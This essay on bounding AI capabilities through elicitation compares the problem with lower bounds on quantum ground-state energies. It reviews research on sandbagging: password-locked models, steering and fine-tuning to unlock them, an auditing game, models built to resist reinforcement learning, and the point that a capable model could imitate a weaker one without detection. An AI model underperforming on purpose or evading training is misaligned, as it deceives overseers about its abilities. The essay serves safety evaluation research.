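*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, lists three such causes. Safety training may have left the model averse to dangerous tasks, so it refuses them or does them badly. The model may imitate people because it learned from human writing, even where it could do better by working differently. Or it may sandbag, meaning it underperforms strategically, for example to appear safer than it is. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, cites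 2024 experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which two Claude models appear to have sandbagged to serve a goal acquired in training.

A model that holds back scores further below C, so the lower bound S(e) ≤ C still holds. But the possibility of holding back makes failures weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability. Suppose a model has an ability, and each of fifty elicitation methods has an independent 10% chance of revealing it. The chance that all fifty fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If there is also a 5% chance that the model is holding back in a way that defeats every method, the chance of fifty failures rises to about 5.5%, and adding more methods of the same kind can never bring it below 5%.

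Refusal is the easiest of the three causes to deal with. Developers can train a "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows instructions without refusing. Redwood Research expects this to remove most aversion to harm, because the aversion shows up on many tasks and developers can train on some of them. But sandbagging could be limited to the few tasks that matter most, in which case general training might never affect it.

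### Models with a known hidden ability

Naturally occurring cases are hard to study because nobody knows what the model could do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained strong models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

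On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Eight examples recovered most of it on competition maths problems, according to a talk by one of the researchers (Krasheninnikov, 2024, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*). Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because the answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits of information. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

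The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model whose solutions were often wrong, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below their results with the password. Adding more of these demonstrations didn't close the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score the model's attempts but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden performance on coding but did worse on maths, where the locked model imitated such a poor mathematician that it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. When the locked model produced random tokens instead, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

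In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. They also built a more robust kind of locked model using circuit-breaking, which changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers when the password is missing. Prompting recovered the abilities of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but steering didn't. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

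### Steering that works

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, partly overturned the result on steering. Let h be the list of numbers that describes a model's internal activity at one layer, and let v be a direction, of length 1, along which the locked and unlocked states differ. The usual kind of steering adds a fixed amount along v. Le and colleagues instead set the value along v to t, the value it has when the model answers honestly:

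h → h − (h·v)v + t·v

In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the value along v was −28 in the locked state and +68 in the unlocked state. Accuracy stayed low until the value reached roughly +31, about 61% of the way between them, and then rose steeply. Setting the value to zero therefore recovered only 26% of the hidden performance. A change in the right direction can seem to have no effect if it is too small to reach the steep rise.

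With t set to the honest value, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on eleven locked models. On three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed on circuit-broken models because their later layers undid the change.

The method needs a few examples of the model answering honestly. Le and colleagues used the password to get them from these locked models, but a tester who had the password wouldn't need an elicitation method. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) deals with this by comparing the locked model's ordinary answers with answers whose opening words the tester supplies. Supplying the opening restores part of the ability, so these answers approximate the honest state.

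### A test with unlabelled models

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where a blue team had to work out which of five models were sandbagging. A red team had prepared the models so that two underperformed on at least one evaluation and three were honest. Some models also had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

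The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and correctly classified one of the five models. They concluded that only Cedar was safe to deploy, but Cedar was in fact sandbagging. They were also confident that Yew, an honest model, was sandbagging. Yew was a small Llama model that the red team had padded with layers that did nothing. The padding made it look larger than it was, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

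The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, and got two out of five right. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time to try it on the second, Oak, and learned only after the game that it worked. The same training also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions. On tic-tac-toe, it raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

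If an honest model's score rises after training on one demonstration, the gain is a false alarm for someone trying to catch sandbagging. It may still be a valid result for someone estimating C, if the allowed methods include that training. The tic-tac-toe scores are an exception because the demonstration supplied the answer.

### Calibrating on artificial locks

Password-locked models do for elicitation what exactly solved systems do for numerical methods in physics. Wu and colleagues could calibrate the V-score because they knew the true ground-state energy of some systems. With a locked model, testers can calculate the fraction of the hidden performance that a method recovers:

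R = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 74% after elicitation, then R is 0.9. But the password score is a less reliable reference than an exact energy. On a set of hacking exercises, Oak gained about 35 points from one demonstration but only 13 from its password, so its R was about 2.7.

The larger doubt is whether a calibration on artificial locks applies to natural underperformance. Solved and unsolved systems in physics obey the same quantum mechanics, but a lock that researchers install in a few hours of training may work quite differently from a tendency that develops by accident over a long training run. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their locked models could follow a simple rule about the password. They also note that they trained the strong models specifically on the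 tested tasks, which may have made the hidden abilities unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

Le and colleagues found a different direction v depending on whether they had produced the underperformance by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The direction found for a prompted model didn't restore the performance of a fine-tuned one, so a tester who had calibrated this method on one kind of underperformance could easily miss another.

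A method can also succeed on a test model for a reason that wouldn't apply to other models. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training that restored the performance of models whose system prompts told them to sandbag. The training worked because it made the models worse at following system prompts in general, so it might not help with a model that underperformed for any other reason.

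Redwood Research adds that researchers can build a test only around an ability they already know how to elicit, since otherwise they would have no score to compare with. The hardest abilities to elicit are therefore missing from the calibration. Physicists have a similar problem, because the systems they can solve exactly tend to be the easy ones.

### What an evaluator can tell apart

Mahran asks what an evaluator could establish from a model's replies alone, no matter how good the prompts are. The answer depends on the evaluator's discrimination, meaning which inputs it can tell apart. For example, a judge who reads only the last line of a maths solution can't distinguish two solutions with the same last line. Mahran divides all possible inputs into classes, where an agent can't tell apart inputs in the same class, and assumes that the agent's reply depends only on the class. One agent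 is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can.

An examinee that is at least as sharp as its evaluator has enough information to work out how the evaluator sees any input. It can therefore reply exactly as a peer of the evaluator would, and if it does, its replies won't show any extra sharpness.

A coarser examinee has no such option. Suppose it can't distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can, and no single reply is acceptable for both. It has to treat them alike, so it gets at least one wrong, and an evaluator who tries both will notice. Replying at random helps only a little. If the examinee gives an acceptable reply to one input with probability p, it does so for the other with probability at most 1 − p, so it passes both with probability at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. The evaluator can reduce this bound to 4⁻ᵐ by repeating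 the pair m times.

The asymmetry arises because an agent must see a distinction to act on it, but can ignore one that it sees. Passing every test therefore shows that the examinee discriminates at least as finely as the evaluator, but not how much more finely it might.

Mahran illustrates this with 20 worked solutions, one with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning for each final answer from 0 to 9. In what Mahran calls an echo test, the evaluator sends a solution and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that solution. The table compares an evaluator that reads only the final answer with one that also checks the reasoning. Every examinee except the cooperative one always replies with valid reasoning.

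| Examinee | Passes, evaluator reads the answer only | Passes, evaluator reads answer and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads both and cooperates | 20 | 20 |
| Reads both but replies as if it saw only the answer | 20 | 10 |
| Reads only the answer | 20 | 10 |
| Reads only the answer and mistakes 8 for 3 | 18 | 9 |

The answer-only evaluator can't separate the top three examinees. The sharper evaluator can confirm that the cooperative one reads the reasoning, but it can't tell the examinee that ignores the reasoning from the one that can't see it. If the answer-only evaluator treated failure as a sign of sandbagging, it would flag only an honest examinee with poor eyesight, because that is the only one it fails. The blue team made much the same mistake with Yew.

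These theorems concern discrimination, which is necessary but not sufficient for competence. A model that can't distinguish two questions with different answers must get one of them wrong. But a program that copies its input passes every echo test and can't solve anything, so passing doesn't establish a lower bound on C. Mahran accepts that a system able to copy its prompt already distinguishes every input. Most language models can copy prompts of moderate length. Their wrong answers are usually failures of competence, so the result about coarser examinees rarely applies to them.

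The more important result for language models is that a model that can do a task may be able to give the same answers as a model that can't. If the imitation is exact, no evaluator, however skilled, can detect it from behaviour. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating.

That conclusion seems right, although exact imitation is an extreme case. A model that behaved like a weaker one on every input would never use its hidden ability unless somebody changed the model. The practical danger is a model that matches the weaker one on the inputs testers try but differs on some others. A different test could expose it in principle, but nobody can try every input.

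Mahran's result also applies only to a model that stays the same during the evaluation, and testers with access to the weights can change the model. Mahran describes experiments by Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to models' weights. Honest models got worse as the noise increased, while models instructed to underperform improved at some noise levels on all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. But Le and colleagues found that noise failed on all eleven of their locked models. Fine-tuning has a much better record, and Redwood Research has set out why it should work.

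### When training removes underperformance

Redwood Research's argument has three steps. A model that underperforms on the test tasks will probably also underperform on similar training tasks. If the training signal penalizes underperformance, training discourages it. This should work quickly, because ceasing to hold back is a simple change that requires no new skill. The results with one demonstration fit this argument well.

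Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* makes the claim more precise for training on demonstrations. After enough training, the model should perform at least at the level of the demonstrations or of its ability to imitate them, whichever is lower. Suppose testers train a model on grandmasters' chess games. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster, its real strength before training was probably below that level. If it now plays as well as a grandmaster, it may have been stronger than a grandmaster all along.

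Mahran's theorem is compatible with Redwood Research's argument because the theorem applies to a model left unchanged, while the argument depends on changing the model through training. Training lets testers drop the assumption that the model cooperates, but they then have to assume that the training worked, and that assumption can fail in several ways.

The training signal may not penalise underperformance. This happens if the graders can't recognise better work, or if the people writing demonstrations are less capable than the model. The Llama 7B experiment showed the effect on a small scale. A model may also do best with an approach that no person would use. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like the experts could make them worse.

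Training may also miss the tasks on which the model holds back. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that the developer did not train on that task. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one task often restored Cedar's performance on others, because Cedar underperformed broadly, but that this did not work against narrow sandbagging like Oak's. Training on the test tasks avoids this problem but may teach the model the skill being tested.

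Even on the right tasks, training may be too weak to stop a model from holding back. Good demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them for a difficult task. If the model holds back only rarely, correcting this barely raises its average score, so training may not correct it.

Reinforcement learning can also fail because a model that is holding back may never make the attempts that training would reinforce. In one method, Greenblatt and colleagues generated 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in all. If a model succeeded once in a million attempts, a run of that size would have about a 3% chance of producing at least one success. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted reinforcement learning in this way, though fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered their abilities.

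Redwood Research also raises two more speculative possibilities. A future model might learn while in use, for example from a month of work, and so acquire abilities that developers can't train it to display. A very advanced model might interfere with the training itself.

The company with the difficult repair can check some of these conditions. Suppose it fine-tunes the model on a few similar repairs by its best engineers, and the model still succeeds only about once in 60 attempts. The testers should find out whether the model learned to reproduce the engineers' work on other repairs, and whether it might do better with an approach that no engineer would take. They can also make several copies of the model, lock each in a different way on repairs the model is known to be capable of, and apply the same training. If the training unlocks every copy but leaves the original at one success in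 60, the model probably can't do the repair reliably, unless it is holding back in a way unlike any of the locks.

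## Finding limits from the other side

Even after training that unlocks every locked copy, one success in 60 doesn't prove that the company's model can't do the repair reliably. Physicists can prove the corresponding limit, a lower bound on E0, with information that trial energies don't contain. The limits evaluators can prove likewise depend on what they know, beyond test scores, about the model, the task and the people who might misuse it.

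### Temple's inequality

The mathematician George Temple published one of the oldest lower bounds on E0 in 1928. It uses a trial's average energy E, its energy variance Var, and one fact from elsewhere, the second-lowest energy level E1. If E is below E1, then

E0 ≥ E − Var / (E1 − E)

To prove it, consider the product (En − E0)(En − E1) for each level En. The product is zero for the two lowest levels and positive or zero for all the others, so its average over the trial's probabilities |cn|² can't be negative. Multiplying out gives

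Σ |cn|² (En − E0)(En − E1) = Var − (E − E0)(E1 − E) ≥ 0

and dividing by E1 − E, which is positive, gives the inequality.

For the parabola in the box, E is 5 in units of ħ²/m with L = 1. Applying Ĥ to the parabola gives the constant 1, whose squared norm is 1. Dividing by the parabola's own squared norm, 1/30, gives 30 as the average of the squared energy, so the variance is 30 − 25 = 5. The student has to use the squared norm of Ĥψ because the constant doesn't vanish at the walls, so Ĥ can't be applied to it again. Doing so anyway would give zero, because the second derivative of a constant is zero, and therefore an impossible variance of −25.

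The second level is 19.74, so Temple's inequality gives E0 ≥ 5 − 5/14.74, or about 4.661. The parabola is symmetric about the middle of the box and the second level is antisymmetric, so the parabola has no overlap with it. The third level, 44.41, can therefore replace E1 in the proof, which raises the bound to 4.873. This is a bound on the lowest symmetric level, which in this box is the ground state.

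| Trial | Upper bound on E0 | Lower bound, second level | Lower bound, third level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parabola | 5.000 | 4.661 | 4.873 |
| Adjustable trial, b ≈ 1.13 | 4.93487 | 4.93332 | 4.93429 |

With the adjustable trial, the student knows that E0 is between 4.93429 and 4.93487 without solving for it. This is much better than seeing that the energy has stopped falling, because the width of the interval is a proven limit on the remaining error.

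The example is a little artificial, since anyone who knows the second level of this box exactly also knows the first. But a rough figure for E1 is enough, as long as it is not too high. If the student could prove only that E1 is at least 10, the parabola would still give E0 ≥ 4. If the student wrongly believed that E1 was 100, the formula would give a false lower bound of 4.947, above the true value of 4.935, and neither the trial energy nor its variance would reveal the error.

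The condition that E is below E1 matters just as much. The wave sin(2πx/L) has zero variance and an energy of 19.74, so without the condition the formula would wrongly give 19.74 as a lower bound on E0. To use Temple's inequality, a physicist must therefore already have a lower bound on E1, and finding one is the same kind of problem as finding a lower bound on E0.

*Finite-volume and thermodynamic-limit lower bounds for the coherently driven Bose–Hubbard model* (Janowicz, Kaleta and colleagues, 2026) solves that problem for particles that hop between the sites of a lattice and repel each other. It splits the Hamiltonian into a sum of squares, which can't be negative, and a remainder simple enough to solve exactly. Leaving out the squares can't raise any energy level, so the remainder's lowest level is a lower bound on E0 and its second level is a lower bound on E1. The bound on E1 can be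 used in Temple's inequality.

The method works less well on large systems. Temple's inequality applies only if the trial's energy exceeds the remainder's lowest level by less than the gap between the remainder's two lowest levels. That excess grows in proportion to the number of sites, while the gap doesn't. If the excess were 0.1 per site and the gap were 1, the inequality would stop applying at ten sites. The bound from the remainder alone would still hold, but lower bounds vary in quality, just as trial wavefunctions do, and this one can be loose. At one setting it is −2.96 per site, compared with about −2.60 from a numerical calculation on a four-site chain. A simpler method, which solves each pair of neighbouring sites separately and adds up the results, gives a tighter bound of −2.64.

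### Minimising over too large a set

A more general way to get a lower bound is to search a set that contains all the physical states and some impossible ones. *Local Relaxation Hierarchies for Quantum Ground State Energies* (Lin, Rivera Cardoso and Bondesan, 2026) describes this approach, called relaxation, alongside trial methods. Trial methods search only some of the physical states and may miss the ground state, so they give upper bounds. A relaxation drops some of the conditions that a physical state must satisfy. Its search still includes the ground state, so its minimum can't be above E0.

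For example, suppose three spins sit in a row, and each neighbouring pair has its lowest energy, −3/4 in suitable units, when the two spins form a singlet, a state in which they always point in opposite directions. Minimising the energy of each pair separately gives a total of −3/2. As Lin and colleagues point out, no quantum state puts the middle spin in a singlet with both neighbours, even though both singlets give the middle spin the same state when it is taken alone. The three spins therefore can't reach −3/2, but it is still a valid lower bound on their ground-state energy. Putting the first two spins in a singlet and pointing the third in any direction gives an upper bound of −3/4. The true ground-state energy is −1.

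Semidefinite relaxations apply this idea to large systems. Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Ground-State Certification of Quantum Spin Systems via Structured Noncommutative Polynomial Optimization*, explain the version that physicists use most. Instead of a quantum state, the computer works with a list of averages, such as the average product of two neighbouring spins. The energy is a weighted sum of these averages. Every physical state gives averages that satisfy two kinds of condition:

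- The averages must respect the algebra of the spin operators. For example, the square of a spin component along any axis is a known constant.
- For any combination A of the operators on the list, the average of A†A can't be negative. This amounts to requiring that a certain matrix of averages has no negative eigenvalues, a property called positive semidefinite.

The computer finds the lowest energy among all lists that satisfy these conditions. Some of those lists belong to no physical state, so the result is a lower bound. Adding longer products of operators removes more of the impossible lists and raises the bound towards E0, but the calculation grows quickly. They used symmetries to treat square lattices of up to 16 × 16 spins, where earlier work had stopped at 10 × 10.

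*Two-Sided Bounds on Ground State Properties in Lattice Gauge Theories* (Vallée, Kelman et al., 2026) combines both kinds of bound in simplified models of the theories that describe fundamental forces. A trial method gives the upper bound on E0, and a semidefinite relaxation gives the lower one. The gap between the bounds was 0.04% of the energy for a one-dimensional system of 129 sites and 2.08% for a two-dimensional system of 97 sites. The trial method can get stuck before it reaches its best energy, but that would only widen the interval between the bounds. The interval also makes it possible to bound other properties, by searching for their largest and smallest values compatible with an energy inside it.

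An evaluator would find the equivalent useful: a report that a model's best achievable score is between 71% and 72%. Deriving it the same way would require a short list of conditions that the result of every possible prompt and scaffold must satisfy, and that are strong enough to exclude high scores. Physicists have such conditions because they know the algebra of their operators, but nobody has them for a large language model on a realistic task.

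### No efficient method for every system

Even in physics, useful two-sided bounds can be hard to compute. Lin and colleagues note that estimating the ground-state energy of a system with local interactions, to a precision that tightens moderately as the system grows, is QMA-complete. QMA is the class of problems for which a quantum computer can quickly check a "yes" answer, given the right quantum state as evidence. QMA-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and under standard assumptions neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve every case of them efficiently. According to Klep, Leijenhorst and Magron (2026), in *Quantitative semidefinite certificates for ground-state energies of Pauli Hamiltonians*, the problem is this hard even when each interaction involves only two qubits (two-state quantum systems).

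The definition of QMA includes the asymmetry between success and failure. A low-energy state is short evidence that E0 is low, and a quantum computer could check it. Nobody knows of equally short evidence for every system where E0 is high, and most experts doubt that it always exists.

Klep and colleagues also proved the first explicit accuracy guarantees for the lower levels of the semidefinite method, where the level is the length of the operator products, but these guarantees are weak. If only pairs of qubits interact and the energies are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the whole range has a width of 2. With the largest constant their formula allows, the guaranteed error in a large system drops below 2 only once the level reaches roughly 70% of the number of qubits. Vallée and colleagues used level 3 for their one-dimensional system. Their interval was narrow because the system was favourable,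 which they learned only by calculating both bounds.

### When a solver's bound is false

The proof that a relaxation gives a bound assumes an exact solution, but computers round numbers. *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum theory* (Naceur, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that rounding made some supposed bounds false. One of the test problems was the CHSH inequality, which concerns correlations between measurements on two separated particles. Quantum theory allows a maximum of 2√2, or about 2.828427124746, but a standard commercial solver returned a lower number, 2.828427122879, as an upper bound.

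The error is only in the ninth decimal place, within the solver's stated tolerance, but a bound is invalid if the true value is on the wrong side of it by any amount. In a larger set of related problems, the numerical bound was wrong in 6 of 20 cases in one group and 26 of 66 in another. Researchers often use one bound in the next calculation, so a small error can invalidate a chain of conclusions.

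To repair the solver's output, Naceur and colleagues round it to exact fractions, adjust the fractions until the required equations hold exactly, and then loosen the bound just enough to restore the positivity condition. For CHSH this gives 2.828427125402, which is slightly above the true maximum, as an upper bound should be.

### What a model's size rules out

Some upper limits on AI models are as rigorous as those in physics. For example, a model with one billion 16-bit weights stores them in 2 GB. Without tools or a long prompt, it can't reproduce 3 GB of random data.

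The proof is a counting argument. If the software that runs the model is fixed, the weights, the prompt and any random seed determine the output. The weights take up 16 billion bits. If the prompt and seed together take up P bits, there are at most 2^(16 billion + P) different outputs, but there are 2^(24 billion) possible 3 GB files. The chance that a randomly chosen file is among the outputs is therefore at most 2^(P − 8 billion), which is effectively zero for any prompt of ordinary length.

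This is a universal claim, and nobody has to try any prompts to establish it. It covers every short prompt and every fine-tuning run, including methods that no one has invented yet. It also works like a relaxation, because it allows every setting of the weights, including settings that no training would produce.

This limit on memorisation reveals little about dangerous abilities. It applies only to random data, because a short program can generate 3 GB of the digits of π, and only if the model has no tool that can read the file. A program that exploits a security flaw may be only a few kilobytes long, far below the capacity of even a small model. Counting can therefore refute the claim that a small model has memorised a huge database word for word, but it can't show that the model is unable to break into a network.

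### What the architecture rules out

A second set of proofs concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of successive steps for each token however long the input is. Some tasks seem to need more steps as they get longer. For example, the obvious way to find the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of swaps is to follow the swaps one at a time.

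William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with limited numerical precision, answering in a single token, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that very wide circuits can solve in a fixed number of steps. The cup problem is among the hardest in another class, NC¹. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no such transformer can solve the cup problem for lists of every length. But when Merrill and Sabharwal published their proof, complexity theorists had only conjectured that NC¹ was larger, so the limit on the cup problem was conditional.

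In 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved another limit without relying on a conjecture. They studied a task in which each look-up determines where to look next. When the number of look-ups equals the number of layers, a transformer answering directly needs a width that grows as a power of the input length. A transformer of fixed size must therefore fail at this task once the input is long enough.

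Both results concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, and neither gives a useful length at which a commercial model must start to fail. They also assume that the model answers at once. A model that can write out its reasoning can note the order of the cups after every swap, which makes each swap easy. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that, with enough written steps, transformers can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable (polynomial) time.

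Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities nearly always allow written reasoning, and usually tools as well, so these limits don't apply to their results. The limits are more relevant to whether a model could plan something without writing it down, which matters to people who monitor models by reading their reasoning. Even there, they rule out only plans that need many dependent steps between one token and the next, and they don't set a maximum number of steps for a given model.

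### Zero successes in 60 attempts

Statistics can give an upper limit for any task, but only for a fixed protocol. The company's first scaffold failed on all 60 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate per attempt is below 4.9%. A convenient approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

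At a success rate of 4.9% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.951^100, or about 99.3%. The 60 failures are therefore compatible with near-certain success for an attacker who makes 100 attempts.

To show that an attacker making 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, testers would need to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05%, which takes about 5,840 failures in a row. In general, they need roughly 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will make. Testers can afford this when each attempt is a question that costs a cent, but not when each is a task that takes fifty million tokens.

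The calculation also depends on independence. If a broken network connection caused all 60 failures, the testers have in effect made one attempt.

Testers can extend the limit to a fixed set of methods. If they run 20 scaffolds 60 times each and nothing succeeds, they can divide the 5% error rate by 20 to get an upper limit of about 9.5% on the success rate of the best scaffold. This limit doesn't apply to scaffolds outside the set.

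Random sampling doesn't solve this problem, because it only bounds how common successful methods are, and C depends on the best one. Suppose the allowed methods are a library of 10,000 prompts, each of which either always works or always fails. The testers draw 60 at random and all of them fail. They can conclude that fewer than 4.9% of the prompts work, but nearly 490 still could, and an attacker needs only one.

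### Testers who stand in for attackers

The proofs don't bound the abilities that matter for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the statistics cover too few methods. Evaluators who want an upper limit on these abilities therefore have to add an assumption about people. Redwood Research builds this into its definition of a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on the score a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

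For misuse by people, this is the exception that Barnett and Thiergart allow, and two inequalities make it precise. Let R be the best score that the company's testers reach and K the best score that attackers will reach. The testers' methods are among the allowed ones, so R ≤ C. If the testers are at least as good as the attackers at getting results out of the model, then K ≤ R as well:

K ≤ R ≤ C

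The same score is a lower bound on what the model can do and an upper bound on what the attackers will get it to do. The upper bound is only as reliable as the claim that the testers can get at least as much out of the model as the attackers can.

Redwood Research breaks the procedure into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into the company's code each month. It then builds a test task that resembles the real one or contains easier parts of it. A red team gets the best performance it can from the model on that task, and the developer extrapolates from the result to the original measure. Testing easier parts supports the bound because a model that can't do one necessary part of an attack can't carry out the whole attack. An attacker could do that part by hand, though, so the developer also has to consider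 what attackers can do without the model.

Comparing testers with attackers mostly means comparing their labour and skill. Redwood Research imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all those terrorists, and its members are probably more skilled. It is not more capable than everyone who works on openly published models combined, but when those people publish a better scaffold, the team can read about it as easily as a terrorist can, so it should stay ahead of the terrorists.

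The number of attackers matters because a red team that is better than each attacker can still be worse than all of them together. Suppose a red team has a 90% chance of finding the one prompt that unlocks a dangerous ability, and each of 100 attackers has a 5% chance. If the attackers work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 99.4%. The team has to match the whole group, and it also has to match the time they are willing to spend, since a team with two weeks before a release may face people with two years.

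The comparison is weakest when conditions change. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a team to stand in for the entire machine-learning research community over the coming years. It instead proposes limiting each evaluation to a period in which methods stay roughly fixed, and repeating it as they improve. The developer can also leave a safety margin for imperfect elicitation. This approach works if the model runs on the developer's secure servers, because the developer can still restrict it if a later test shows that the old limit was wrong. Once the weights are public or stolen, a repeat test may still reveal the error, but nobody can withdraw the model.

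For misuse by people, the argument is probably the most useful of the upper limits when a developer decides whether to release a model. It doesn't cover a model that acts on its own or deliberately underperforms.

### Forecasts in place of guarantees

Apollo Research (2024), which evaluates AI models for safety, agrees with Barnett and Thiergart that evaluators have no way to put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. A forecast is a more modest goal than a guarantee against every future prompt and scaffold. Evaluators could estimate, for example, what a determined group with $1 million could get a model to do within four years, and give a 95% range instead of a single figure. If the top of that range crossed a danger threshold, the developer would treat the model as dangerous.

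Testers can estimate an upper limit on a new model's score from how much earlier models' scores rose. Suppose they have records of 19 earlier models' scores on the same test, and the largest rise in the two years after a model's first evaluation was 30 points. If the new model is no more likely than any of the others to have the largest rise of the twenty, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that its score will rise by more than 30 points. Its first score plus 30 is then a 95% upper limit for the next two years.

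The weak point is the assumption that the new model resembles the old ones. A record that ended before November 2025, for example, would have underestimated how much newer models gain from large token budgets. The recorded rises are also lower bounds, because people stop working on old models when new ones come out. Nobody knows how well most 2023 models would perform with today's scaffolds.

Evaluators can also estimate an upper limit on a model's ability from tasks where elicitation is probably good. Developers put much more training and scaffolding into programming than into messier work such as running a small business. A cautious forecaster could assume that, with better elicitation, a model would do as well at the messy work as it already does at programming tasks of similar difficulty. This estimate depends on a judgement about which tasks are comparable, and it could be too low if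 the model is unusually good at the messy work.

A forecast can be scored, unlike a claim that a model "cannot" do something. If a group of testers publishes a hundred 95% limits, later results should exceed about five of them. If the results exceed twenty, the testers should set higher limits. But the results take years to arrive, and by then the testers will be evaluating different models with different methods.

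A 95% limit may also be too weak for the worst risks. If developers release 20 models and each independently has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. By the same reasoning as before, a 99.9% limit based only on past cases would require records of 999 comparable models. No such records exist for frontier models, so any confidence beyond about 95% has to come from judgement about the particular model and the people likely to misuse it.

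## Wording the finding and acting on it

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has a reliable upper limit on what it can do. The decision then depends on how the testers describe their results, and after 60 failed attempts they could write a careful statement or a false one.

### Four verdicts

Testers can reach four verdicts about an ability, and each needs different evidence.

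| Verdict | Evidence needed | What would overturn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shown able | At least one genuine success under an allowed method | Discovering that the success was false |
| Not shown able | Failures under the methods tried | One genuine success under any allowed method |
| Unlikely to be able under stated conditions | Failures, plus evidence that the search was good | A genuine success, or signs that the search was poor |
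| Proved unable under stated assumptions | A proof, or a complete test of a small set of methods | A false assumption or a mistake in the proof |

With only the plain prompt, Jo could have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was "not shown able" to answer the car wash question. The STAR template changed the verdict to "shown able", although the model was the same.

To move from "not shown able" to "unlikely to be able", testers need evidence of how well they searched. It helps if several methods with different weaknesses all failed, if the same training unlocked password-locked copies of the model, and if the testers are at least as skilled as the people they are worried about. Testers should also specify who those people are. AISI points out that malicious actors vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, so an ability may be out of reach for an amateur working alone but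 not for a government laboratory.

Testers should keep the word "cannot" for the last verdict. They can say that a one-billion-weight model cannot store 3 GB of random data, but they can rarely say that a model cannot do something dangerous. Physicists make a similar distinction. A low V-score makes it likely that a trial energy is close to E0, while Temple's inequality proves a limit on how far it is from E0, provided that the estimate of E1 is not too high.

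### Zero in sixty, written badly and written well

Return to the company's first scaffold, before the second one produced a pass. A bad summary of the 60 failures would be:

> Our model can't repair complex software. It failed every test we gave it.

"Complex software" turns one repair into a whole field of work. "Every test" hides the fact that the testers used a single method, and "can't" is a claim about all the methods they didn't use. The summary also leaves out which version of the model they tested. Here is a better one, with invented details:

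> From 2 to 6 November, testers asked version 2.1 of the model, without its content filter, to repair one fault in a large program. The model made 60 separate attempts with the same prompt and scaffold, and a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt. No attempt passed the hidden tests, so at 95% confidence this method succeeds less than 4.9% of the time. Fourteen attempts hit the limit, and four of those were still making progress. The testers tried no other scaffold and no fine-tuning. They have not shown whether the model can make this repair.

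When the second scaffold passes once in 60 runs, the bad summary becomes false, but every sentence about the first test in the better summary is still true. The testers only need to add that the model has now made the repair once and that the new method's success rate is at least 0.09% at 95% confidence.

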